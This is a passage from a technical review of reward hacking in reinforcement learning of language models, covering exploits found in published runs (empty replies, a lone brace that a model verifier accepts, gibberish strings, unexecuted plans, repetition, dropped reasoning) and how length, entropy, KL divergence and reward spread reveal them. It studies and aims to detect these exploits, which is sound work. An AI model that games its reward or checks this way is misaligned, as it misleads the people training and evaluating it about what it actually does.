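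*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) shows another route to short answers. The policy searched a medical library and then answered health questions. A checker, GPT-4o-mini in the run of interest, split each answer into claims and tested each claim against the retrieved text. The reward for a matching answer rose with the average score of its claims.

Averaging the claims' scores gives the policy a reason to drop its riskier claims. An answer with three claims that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.57, while an answer with only the first claim gets 0.9. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the trained policy replied in 85 characters that it may not, and advised against eating them. A policy trained with a different checker wrote 394 characters. The reward also had a small term that increased with length only up to 80 characters.

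Ji and colleagues closed each shortcut as they found it, but the policy then learned another. After the very short answers, it stopped searching the library, and later it answered in languages other than English, which the checker's English prompt could not handle properly. The evidence that the short answers were worse comes partly from BERTScore, which measures similarity to answers written by physicians. The difference was small, with a score of 0.591 compared with 0.600 for a policy trained with a more moderate checker. The short reply about psoriasis is reasonable as far as it goes, but it leaves out most of what a patient would want to know.

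### Three exploits of a learned process reward

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, April 2025) describes exploits that affect length in different ways. Its method, PURE, trains a policy on the step-by-step scores of a process reward model. The reward model was not given reference answers, so the runs are indirect evidence about verifiers that compare answers. The policies were three Qwen2.5 models, trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Software split each response into steps at blank lines.

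One exploit was to plan a solution without carrying it out. It appeared when the algorithm credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, as is usual in reinforcement learning. In a training example from Cheng and colleagues, the policy analysed a complex-number problem in three steps and then made mistakes in a six-step solution. The last column of the table shows the credit under their alternative, which depends almost entirely on the lowest score from each step onwards.

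| Step | Content | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Analysis | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Analysis | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
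| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With sums, the update makes the analysis more likely and every step of the solution less likely, even the steps that scored well. After many such updates, the policy writes the analysis and leaves out the solution. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one such policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never calculated a number. Runs with summed credit collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, their average benchmark accuracy was about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the starting model.

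The policy could also put its whole response into one very long step. This happened when the algorithm used a faulty baseline, the quantity it subtracts from a reward to obtain the advantage. The baseline was the average score per step in the other responses, but the algorithm subtracted it once for every step. Suppose every response to a problem has a total score of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1. A response with one step gets an advantage of 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5, a response with six steps gets 0, and a response with twelve gets −0.6.

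The policy responded by avoiding blank lines. When asked for the length of a median in a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32, it wrote a full page without a break and answered √545 instead of 30. The number of steps fell to one, while the number of tokens became excessive. Cheng and colleagues removed the bias by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response.

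The last exploit was to give an irrelevant or empty reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. A polite opening contains no error and gets a high score, and if the response ends there, no later step can lower it. This was the most common exploit in runs that used only the process reward model, and it appeared in all of them, even with the improved credit rule. In one such run, it took hold at step 270. The process reward rose while the score from an answer checker, which the researchers logged but did not use for training, fell sharply.

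Only one of the three exploits, the empty reply, resembles the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw. An engineer watching for a falling token count would have missed the other two. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems, about 800, was enough to keep the main mixed-reward run stable, and that run produced the best model in the study.

### The collapse at step 365

Cheng and colleagues also analysed a run in which length rose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with both kinds of reward and doubled the weight of the process reward. Training collapsed at step 365, when reward and accuracy dropped sharply.

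Length and repetition were logged separately for responses that the answer checker accepted and those it rejected. Up to step 360, training was stable, and rejected responses were longer and more repetitive than accepted ones. No accepted response had reached the length limit of 8,192 tokens or been highly repetitive. At step 361, a few accepted responses were highly repetitive. Length and repetition then rose steeply in both groups until step 380. With one update per step, the policy collapsed about five updates after the first warning.

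Cheng and colleagues conclude that the accepted repetitive responses caused the collapse by rewarding the policy for repeating itself. The timing supports this, but training still collapsed when they gave these responses a reward of 0. They think the policy had switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their detector missed because it matches only identical strings. The same result would also follow if an unstable optimiser caused both the repetition and the collapse.

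The fall in reward also distinguishes this run from successful exploitation, in which the verifier reward stays high. The answer checker accepted some responses that it should ideally have rejected because of their form, but the policy received reward for them only briefly.

### Exploits that lengthen responses or leave length unchanged

The policy that Huang and colleagues trained against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B learned a very short exploit and a very long one in the same run. The short one was a single symbol, usually something like an opening brace. In one example, the policy answered the problem 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, whose reference answer was 0.3, with only "{". The verifier treated this as a set containing 0.3, equated the set with the number, and accepted the answer. The reference answer came just before the policy's answer in the verifier's prompt, and the verifier apparently filled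 the open brace with that 0.3.

The long exploit was a string of meaningless characters. In one example, where the reference answer was 2039191, the verifier copied out the string and marked it as equivalent to the reference answer without comparing them.

Random strings are a relatively weak exploit of this verifier, which accepted 10.6% of the 1,000-character strings that Huang and colleagues tested, compared with 29.5% of simple symbols. The original model, which no policy exploited in their runs, accepted more of the random strings, 20.8%. An output that a verifier accepts one time in ten can still receive a positive advantage on problems that the policy almost never solves. The policy may also have found particular strings that worked better than random ones.

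When two exploits differ this much in length, their effects on the mean can cancel out. Suppose honest responses have 600 tokens, 40% of the exploits have one token, and 60% have 1,000. The exploits also average about 600 tokens, so the mean barely changes however common they become. Huang and colleagues published the extracted answers that reached the verifier. The complete rollouts may have been longer, since a policy can write a page of reasoning before giving a single brace as its answer, so the effect on mean length in their run is uncertain.

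The spread of lengths would reveal this mixture, which has a standard deviation of about 490 tokens, but the spread is hard to interpret without the mean. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) studies test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the problems it has to solve without reference answers. With a reward for varied lengths, the mean length was 1,500 to 2,500 tokens and the standard deviation was 1,200 to 1,400. Without that reward, the mean fell to about 1,000 and the standard deviation to between 600 and 800. The paper treats the narrower spread as a sign of shortcut learning. However, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.8 times the mean without the reward and roughly 0.5 to 0.9 times the mean with it, so the responses had become shorter but not clearly more uniform relative to their length.

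Responses get longer when the reward favours something that the policy can keep producing. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an example from training on checkable instructions. To try to preserve quality, the researchers added a bonus for text to which a reference model assigns high probability. Repeated text is very predictable, so the policy learned to repeat itself.

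| Measure | Before training | After training with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability per token | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Mean length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of two-token sequences that are unique | 71% | 18% |
| Response quality | 3.98 | 1.91 |

The bonus was proportional to the exponential of the log-probability, so it rose from about 0.22 to 0.51 of its maximum while quality halved. The bonus itself was flawed, so this could happen without any mistake by the instruction checker.

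Rubric rewards also often lengthen responses, so growth alone is weak evidence of exploitation. In the medical runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, mean length grew to 4.1 times its starting value with the weak verifier and 2.8 times with the strong one. In the science runs, it grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times, respectively. The exploited runs grew more, but an alarm set at twice the starting length would also have gone off in the medical run with the strong verifier. The researchers argue that length cannot explain why the runs developed differently. Plesner and colleagues also saw responses grow from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900 on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks.

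Some exploits do not show in a length curve. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, explanations that cited too many features became somewhat shorter during training, but so did explanations from policies trained with the exact checker.

### Nine tokens and a correct answer

Response length can also drop suddenly when the verifier judges the answer correctly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (May 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two ideas for a given research goal had done better on a public benchmark. A program checked each prediction against the recorded result and gave +3 for the right choice and −3 for the wrong one. It also added or subtracted 0.5 for the tags that enclose the model's reasoning, and another 0.5 for the word that introduces the answer.

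Near step 24,000, mean response length rose sharply and reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while reward returned to its earlier level. The policy now wrote only the tags, the introductory word and its choice, with no reasoning.

Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking, but the model's accuracy makes that description debatable. They also trained a variant that first learned from 170 worked explanations and kept its reasoning throughout. The table compares this variant with the nine-token model and with a model trained by supervised learning to output only the choice. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the correct idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

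| Test set | Nine-token model | Variant that kept its reasoning | Supervised, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 72.7% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| Other research fields | 46.0% | 48.4% | 45.7% |
| Test set from another research group | 65.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% |

On the main test set, the nine-token model was ahead by 12 of 869 pairs, within the margin of error. It did worse on one of the two remaining sets and better on the other. The supervised model never wrote reasoning and had the highest accuracy on the main set. Visible reasoning does not seem to have been necessary for these models to predict well.

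The nine-token model might have relied on description length as a shortcut. On the hardest pairs, it was right 79% of the time when the better idea had the longer description and 59% when it had the shorter one. But the variant with reasoning had a similar gap, 71% against 57%, so the loss of reasoning is not an obvious cause.

Whether the run contains an exploit depends on the task. If the task was only to predict the better idea, there was no exploit, because the program judged the predictions correctly and the policy found an efficient way to make them. If the policy also had to explain its predictions, as the designers intended, then it exploited the format score, which included 0.5 for the reasoning tags even when they were empty. The program could not judge explanations, so only the format score was open to exploitation.

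The task made this outcome likely because it had only two possible answers. A policy that guesses is right half of the time, and it can use what it learns about the ideas to guess better without writing out any steps. A policy can't succeed this way on a mathematics problem whose answer is 2039191, unless the verifier accepts something other than the answer.

Mule and colleagues tried to restore the reasoning with a penalty for responses under 600 characters and a stronger KL penalty. The policy then repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice, which restored the mean length but not the reasoning. Under Dr. GRPO, even a model that started with worked explanations gradually shortened them to superficial remarks. For example, it preferred an idea for being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

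### Telling an exploit from an efficient answer

An alarm on mean length is most useful for exploits that omit the solution, such as a heading, a symbol or an empty reply. But a very short exploit has to make up about a fifth of all rollouts before the mean falls by 20%. On problems that normally take a page, it works better to count the accepted responses below a fixed length, such as 30 tokens. That count is near zero in a healthy run, so an exploit stands out even at 2% of rollouts, and an engineer can read those short responses in a few minutes.

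Neither measure helps when the exploit produces responses that look normal. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the policy that appended an easy exercise to its response still wrote a page of mathematics, as did the policy that planned solutions without carrying them out. A minimum length makes exploits harder to detect, because it trains the policy to pad its responses until their length no longer reveals the problem. For the same reason, a length curve is less informative in any run whose reward includes a length term.

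False alarms are also common. Fatemi and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning often shortens correct responses, and the drop may be sudden when a policy stops repeating its checks. A sudden change in length is therefore a reason to test the answers before deciding whether to stop the run.

The simplest test is to mark the final answers of the short responses with a checker that cannot accept an empty answer. A rule-based program is enough for mathematics. The outputs in the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues would score zero, whereas the nine-token predictions keep their score. A small sample is enough to detect a full collapse. If a policy used to solve half of its problems, the chance that 20 genuine attempts are all wrong is about one in a million. For tasks with two or three possible answers, the engineer also needs to compare the score with the score expected from guessing,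 for example by swapping the order of the options as Mule and colleagues did.

If the designer also wants the reasoning, correct final answers are not enough. The engineer can have the policy answer the same problems without writing any reasoning. If accuracy stays the same, the written steps contribute little to the answers, and a reward for the answer alone will not preserve them.

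## Entropy, KL divergence and the spread of rewards

A policy that answers every problem with the same short heading has low entropy, a high KL divergence from its starting model, and little spread in rewards within each group of rollouts. An engineer can log all three measures without a second checker, but each also changes for reasons unrelated to the verifier.

### Entropy when one output takes over

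Entropy should fall when a policy settles on a single accepted string. The outputs of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy show how far it can fall.

| Response | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|
| "Thought Process:" | 94.26% | 0.056 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 3.00% | 0.105 |
| Eleven other openings | 1.98% | 0.118 |
| Total | 99.24% | 0.279 |

The entropy of the whole response is therefore about 0.28 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The other 0.76% of responses would add 0.04 to 0.06 nats, depending on how much they differ from each other.

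A training log shows the mean entropy per token, which looks much less unusual. If the heading takes four tokens, including the one that ends the response, 0.28 nats is about 0.07 per token. An ordinary run can reach that level with responses of normal length. Verma's practitioner book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and attributes this to lost exploration. Multiplying by response length distinguishes the two cases, because a 500-token response at 0.07 per token has a total entropy of 35 nats, over a hundred times that of the heading.

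Mean entropy per token can also react very late. Suppose honest responses have 500 tokens with an entropy of 0.30 nats each, and exploits have five tokens with 0.3 nats in total. When exploits make up half of the rollouts, honest responses still supply 99% of the tokens, so the mean over all tokens is still 0.30. It is 0.27 when exploits reach 95% of rollouts and 0.19 when they reach 99%. Averaging within each response first, as in the definition in *No Free Lunch* (2025), gives short responses more weight, so the mean drops to about 0.25 when exploits make up 50% of rollouts and 0.11 at 95%.

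Entropy may even rise at first. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) derives an approximation for the change in entropy from one update:

change in entropy ≈ −c × Cov(log p, A)

Here c is a positive constant, p is the probability of an output, A is its advantage, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if likely outputs tend to have high advantages. Entropy falls when the update reinforces outputs that are already likely and rises when it reinforces rare ones. A successful exploit starts out rare, so entropy rises and then falls as the exploit spreads. The choice between the exploit and everything else has an entropy of 0.008 nats when the exploit's share is 0.1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.20 at 95%. This change occurs at the token where the exploit departs from an honest response, often the first token, so an average over hundreds of tokens hides it.

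Gibberish can instead raise entropy. A policy that chose each token evenly from 100 characters would have an entropy of 4.6 nats per token. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B learned to output both a single brace and long meaningless strings. The brace should lower entropy, but the strings should raise it if they vary between rollouts.

Few entropy curves have been published for runs in which the policy exploited a model-based verifier. Zhao and colleagues plotted response length and KL divergence for their collapsed run, but not entropy. The predictions above are therefore based mainly on arithmetic and theory.

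### Why healthy runs lose entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy dropped almost immediately and then continued towards zero, while validation performance rose. They fitted the relation with

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is validation performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Performance approaches a ceiling of b − a as entropy runs out.

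In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and performance rose by 76% of its eventual gain. Under the formula, if entropy starts at 0.3 nats and ends near zero, the first 73% of its fall brings 76% of the gain, whatever the values of a and b.

By the time a late exploit appears, the policy may therefore have little entropy left to lose. In the DeepScaleR run of Huang and colleagues, the verifier reward and the reference reward diverged after about 450 iterations. If entropy in that run followed the same course, more than three-quarters of it had been lost by then. The formula cannot describe true accuracy after such a split, because it predicts near-ceiling performance at low entropy, and a policy that always writes a heading has low entropy but solves no problems. An engineer could fit the curve early in a run and check whether accuracy later falls below the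 forecast, but this requires measuring accuracy on held-out problems.

Later studies disagree about how general the relation is. *No Free Lunch* cites it to explain why performance rises as entropy falls, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses it to motivate a method for controlling entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the relation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The formula implies a rank correlation close to −1 between entropy and performance.

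| Benchmark | Correlation between entropy and mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 |
| MATH500 | +0.09 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 |

In one run, Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped, recovered and then stayed near that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of a run without the bonus. A policy can therefore improve without losing entropy, and the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted to entropy and performance seems to describe training without entropy control. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improved performance by preserving entropy and others by minimising it, and asks whether entropy directly affects performance.

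Cui and colleagues also developed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that limit updates on tokens with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage. According to the *Recipe* page of the training library verl, they outperform GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Part of the entropy loss in ordinary runs may therefore hurt performance rather than reflect progress.

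Training settings can change whether entropy rises or falls. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit on probability changes from 0.20 to 0.28, entropy rose instead of falling. Using each batch for more updates made the rise or fall larger, and training on less varied problems led to lower entropy. An unusual entropy curve is therefore informative mainly when compared with runs that have the same settings.

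An entropy bonus can also make entropy rise until the output is gibberish, even when the policy isn't exploiting the verifier. Verma tried a fixed bonus in two versions of the search agent. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was too small, and the policy earned the bonus by writing incoherent text when it was too large. Verma concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting. Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by adjusting their bonus during training.

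Outputs can also become repetitive when the reward is accurate. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to propose improvements to the training of a small language model. Software implemented each proposal, ran it, and based the reward on the resulting loss. At the start, 51 of 128 proposals used one of two simple ideas, either replacing a normalisation layer or averaging saved copies of the model. That number rose to 119 after 68 rounds.

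The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. The policy's reasoning also became shorter. Si and colleagues found that proposals with long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complex, and failed proposals earned no reward. Like many exploited runs, this one combined rising reward, shorter reasoning and repetitive outputs, but the rewarded ideas worked.

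### KL divergence and short fixed outputs

KL divergence is high when the policy often produces something that the starting model almost never did. Suppose the starting model had a 0.0001 probability of producing a response with only a particular heading, and the policy now produces that response every time. The divergence for the whole response is log(1/0.0001), or about 9 nats. If the response is four tokens long, that averages 2.3 nats per token.

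Ordinary learning usually changes the probabilities of many tokens slightly. Raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.53 adds about 0.002 nats to the KL divergence, so if every token in a 500-token response changed this much, the total would be about 1 nat. The table combines this slow drift with the hypothetical exploit from the entropy example. Its per-token averages cover all tokens in the batch.

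| Exploit's share of rollouts | Entropy per token | KL per response | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 4.4 | 0.017 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 8.6 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 9.1 | 0.91 |

At a share of 50%, entropy per token has not changed, but KL per token has grown almost ninefold. KL per token then grows even faster because the exploit adds divergence while shortening the average response. This fits the surge that Zhao and colleagues saw as response length fell.

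Zhao and colleagues' run had a KL penalty, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse. With their coefficient of 0.01, a divergence of 9.2 nats reduces the reward by 0.09, so an exploit increases the net reward if it raises the acceptance rate by more than about nine percentage points. This calculation uses raw rewards of 0 and 1, whereas they normalised the rewards, which changes the threshold.

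The usual estimate of KL divergence is q/p − log(q/p) − 1, where q is the starting model's probability for the sampled token and p is the policy's. This estimate can mislead in small batches once the policy is almost certain of its next token. For example, if the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.999, the true divergence at that position is about 2.3 nats, but the estimate is 1.4 whenever the policy samples that token. About once in a thousand samples, the policy picks a different token, and if the starting model gave that one the remaining 0.9, the estimate jumps to about 890. These rare jumps make the long-run average correct, but in a small batch the curve may look like a plateau with isolated spikes, which an engineer could mistake for optimiser instability.

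Exploits that are common from the start raise KL divergence much less, and they also tend to spread soonest. If an exploit grew from 10% to 100% of rollouts and nothing else about it changed, it would add only log(10), or 2.3 nats, per response. A trigger word inside an otherwise normal response affects one token out of hundreds. If the word went from 5% to 100% of responses, it would add 3 nats at one position, but only 0.006 nats per token when averaged over 500 tokens.

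Slow exploitation is even harder to recognise. A policy that gradually splits its solution into more steps changes many tokens a little at a time, just as a policy learning mathematics does. KL divergence can also rise sharply without an exploit, when the policy adopts a new response style. The nine-token policy of Mule and colleagues probably moved far from its starting model when it dropped its reasoning.

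KL divergence also depends on the choice of reference model. Verma notes that some training methods replace the reference model with a more recent copy of the policy, for example every 100 steps. KL divergence then measures how far the policy has moved since the last replacement, so an exploit that the new reference model already produces no longer stands out.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

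A group in which every rollout gets the same reward provides no reward signal for GRPO, and such groups become more common as the acceptance rate approaches 100%. If the verifier accepts each of eight rollouts independently with 90% probability, about 43% of groups have identical rewards. At 99% probability, the share rises to about 92%.

The policy-gate experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows how much training this can waste. One of its checkers tested only whether an explanation stated the right decision and ignored the reasons. Almost every rollout passed from the first few steps, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The verifier reward stayed at its maximum, while the true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714, a change smaller than the standard error. The table compares this run with others from the experiment and gives two values where there were two random seeds.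 A program calculated the reward in every run.

| Training checker | Steps without a signal, out of 150 | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the stated decision | 137 | 0.714 |
| Rewards recall and ignores precision | 75 | 0.692 |
| Rewards any sufficient set of features | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 26 | 0.865 |
| Exact | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
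| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0 | 0.641 |

The three checkers with the most empty steps all produced poor policies, but so did the noisy checkers, which had no empty steps. Random misreadings give different rewards to equally good explanations. The spread of rewards therefore shows whether a step can change the policy, but not whether the change is an improvement.

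A run can end with a lower true score even when few of its steps provide a training signal. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software, the decision-only checker gave no signal in 113 of 150 steps. With a second seed, the policy's true score ended 0.094 below that of the exact-checker run, about as large a loss as with the checker that rewarded any sufficient set. The verifier reward was still near its maximum. The true score was probably lower because the remaining updates favoured rollouts with the right decision, whatever reasons they contained.

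A solved or very easy task produces the same flat rewards. On real access rules, even the exact checker gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, because most decisions depended on only one or two features and the untrained model already scored 0.759. Verma likewise reports a mathematics run in which a 32-billion-parameter model had zero loss on 70% of its steps but learned steadily from the others.

The reference reward separates these cases. On a solved task, both it and the verifier reward are close to their maximum. In the decision-only run, the verifier reward was 1.000 but the true score was 0.714. Without a reference, fast saturation is weak evidence of exploitation, since a policy is unlikely to master a hard task within a few steps.

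A policy that always writes the same string also produces unanimous groups, even if the verifier often rejects that string. A deterministic verifier gives the same verdict to all eight identical responses to a problem. Suppose every rollout is a single opening brace, which R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted for 63% of problems. Every rollout then earns a reward of 1 in 63% of groups and 0 in the other 37%. The mean reward is 0.63, and no group provides a learning signal.

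In this example, the standard deviation over the whole batch would be 0.48, close to its maximum of 0.5. An engineer who watched only that curve would see high variation, even though the rewards within each group were identical.

Some training software uses dynamic sampling, a technique from *DAPO* that discards unanimous groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. The final batch then never contains a group with zero spread, so the useful number to log is how many groups the software discarded.

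### The dashboard in *What Broke & Why*

Verma's book (first edition, July 2026) combines these curves into a dashboard and suggests thresholds for acting on them. Verma writes that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks.

| Signal | Warning |
|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps |
| Standard deviation of rewards | Falls towards zero |
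| KL divergence | Above about 0.5 |
| Gradient size | Spikes (with a limit of 1.0 on each update) |
| Format errors | Become more frequent |

The claim may reflect real experience, since the book draws on several training projects, but the dashboard chapter doesn't give the number of runs behind the claim, the warning time in each run, or the number of false alarms. Verma describes the levels as starting points and advises readers to measure their own.

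The claim also fits collapses better than successful exploits. When a policy exploits the verifier, the verifier reward may never break, so there may be no event to count back 30 or 100 steps from. Verma's own entry for reward hacking through repetition describes a flat or rising reward, a rising KL divergence and a falling score from a separate judge, usually between steps 50 and 150.

Stopping runs at the suggested entropy level would probably end some healthy ones. If entropy starts at 0.3 and falls by 73% by step 200, the average drop Cui and colleagues found, it reaches 0.08 with about a quarter of the performance gain still to come.

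The chapter doesn't say whether its KL threshold applies to each token or to a whole response. In the hypothetical run above, ordinary drift already amounts to 1.0 per response, so a per-response threshold of 0.5 would trigger the alarm before the exploit had spread. A per-token threshold of 0.5 would trigger it only after the exploit appeared in more than 95% of rollouts.

The book's main example of reward hacking is a search agent with 4 billion parameters. A program, rather than a model-based verifier, calculated its reward by adding a score for the answer to a score for using the retrieved text, then subtracting penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. This formula was flawed because the agent could earn reward for behaviour that looked good even when its answer was wrong.

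| Step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions | Verma's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Real improvement |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Reward hacking |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | "Bad" | Overlong or truncated outputs |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | "Bad" | A doubled length limit had not helped |

The text and the table disagree about when reward and accuracy diverged. The text puts this at step 1,302, with the reward still rising. In the table, accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000, and the training score had collapsed by step 1,302. If the table is right, the divergence began between steps 500 and 1,000, and a held-out test could have revealed it about 300 steps before the collapse. The text also says that the agent learned to search a lot, but the table lists about one query per question at step 1,000. One query is more consistent with the reward formula,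 which penalised extra searches.

The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain. Verma doesn't say how many questions the two percentages cover. Early in the project, the tests had about 36 questions per dataset. With six datasets of that size, and if the two tests were independent, the 6.9-point drop would be about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could have produced it.

The evidence comes from one reward design, under which training collapsed again after the length limit changed. In a later comparison, an agent trained with a similar sum of rewards got worse but did not collapse. By then Verma's standard setup included Clip-Cov, so unstable training may have contributed more to the original collapse than to the fall in accuracy. The timeline of the original run lists no entropy or KL values, so we cannot tell from it whether the dashboard would have given any warning.

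## At which training step exploits appear

Verma's text and table differ by hundreds of steps on when the same search agent failed. The onset of an exploit is hard to identify precisely, partly because most exploits spread gradually, with no clear first step, so anyone who reports an onset has to choose a threshold.

### Definitions of onset

Researchers often estimate the onset of exploitation by looking on a plot for the point where the verifier reward first visibly diverges from a more trusted measure, such as the GPT-4o scores that Huang and colleagues collected at saved checkpoints. The estimate depends on the plot's scale and the spacing of the checkpoints. If checkpoints are 50 steps apart, the estimate is uncertain by about 50 steps.

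Lyu and colleagues count exploits directly. Every ten steps, their policy answers 100 test problems twice, and a program finds the wrong outputs that match a known type of exploit and that the verifier accepts. The onset is the first evaluation at which the share of these outputs is at least 5 percentage points higher than before training, provided the next evaluation also meets this threshold. Measuring from the starting level keeps the verifier's ordinary mistakes out of the count.

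The June 2026 study *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a testbed, CHERRL, that dates an exploit to the first step when the reward gap is large and the exploit is common among high-scoring outputs. The second condition shows that a particular behaviour accounts for the gap.

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues used a simpler and later milestone, the first step at which at least half of all rollouts contain an exploit. The exploit dominates training by then, so this milestone works for measuring how long a run stays usable but not for catching the exploit early.

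The hypothetical exploit that began at 0.1% of rollouts passes 5% at step 81, 20% at step 113 and 50% at step 141. Depending on which of these thresholds they use to define onset, researchers could report onsets up to 60 steps apart for the same run.

These definitions all depend on what the policy writes. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for an earlier stage, when the policy has learned to predict what the reward will accept but the failure is not yet visible.

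### Reported onsets

The table shows when exploits appeared in runs described in earlier sections and in the CHERRL runs described below. In the last column, "about" marks a value read from a curve.

| Source | Policy | Verifier | What marks the onset | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, six runs | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fine-tuned on two exploits | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accepted exploits rise by 5 points | 40–60 |
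| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM and PRM-CoT, without reference answers | Verifier reward reaches 1.0 | 50–100 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | ORM, without reference answers | Accuracy collapses | About 400 |
| Huang and colleagues, WebInstruct-Verified | Qwen2.5-7B | Rules plus R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Rewards visibly diverge | About 200 |
| Huang and colleagues, Skywork-OR1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | Same | About 400 |
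| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | Same | About 450 |
| Cheng and colleagues | A Qwen2.5 model | Process reward model | Empty replies take hold | 270 |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | HealthBench score peaks | 200 |
| CHERRL, six runs | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B with a rubric and an added bias | Joint threshold on gap and prevalence | 68–478 |
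| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B | Program that accepts approximate answers | False positive rate nears 1 | About 50 |
| Verma | A search agent with 4 billion parameters | Program with a flawed formula | Held-out accuracy has fallen | 500–1,000 |

Only the first six rows concern language models that judge whether an answer is correct, and in two of those the verifier had no reference answer. Across the six rows, exploits appear between step 40 and about step 450.

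The table also leaves out every run in which no exploit appeared, such as Huang and colleagues' runs with General-Verifier and xVerify-3B-Ia. A run that ends at step 300 cannot reveal an exploit that would have taken hold at step 400. The steps listed therefore show how soon exploits appeared only in the runs that had them, and the typical wait across all runs is longer.

A single run can also have several onsets. In three of the six runs with two planted exploits, Lyu and colleagues saw the second exploit cross the threshold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. The first onset may therefore mark the start of an exploit that another has replaced by the end of the run.

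### Why step numbers are hard to compare

The amount of training in one step varies between runs. The collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues made one pass over 30,000 problems. At 128 problems per batch, that pass takes about 234 steps, so an exploit cannot appear later than that. At 32 per batch, it takes about 938 steps. A collapse halfway through the data would come at step 117 with the larger batch and step 469 with the smaller one.

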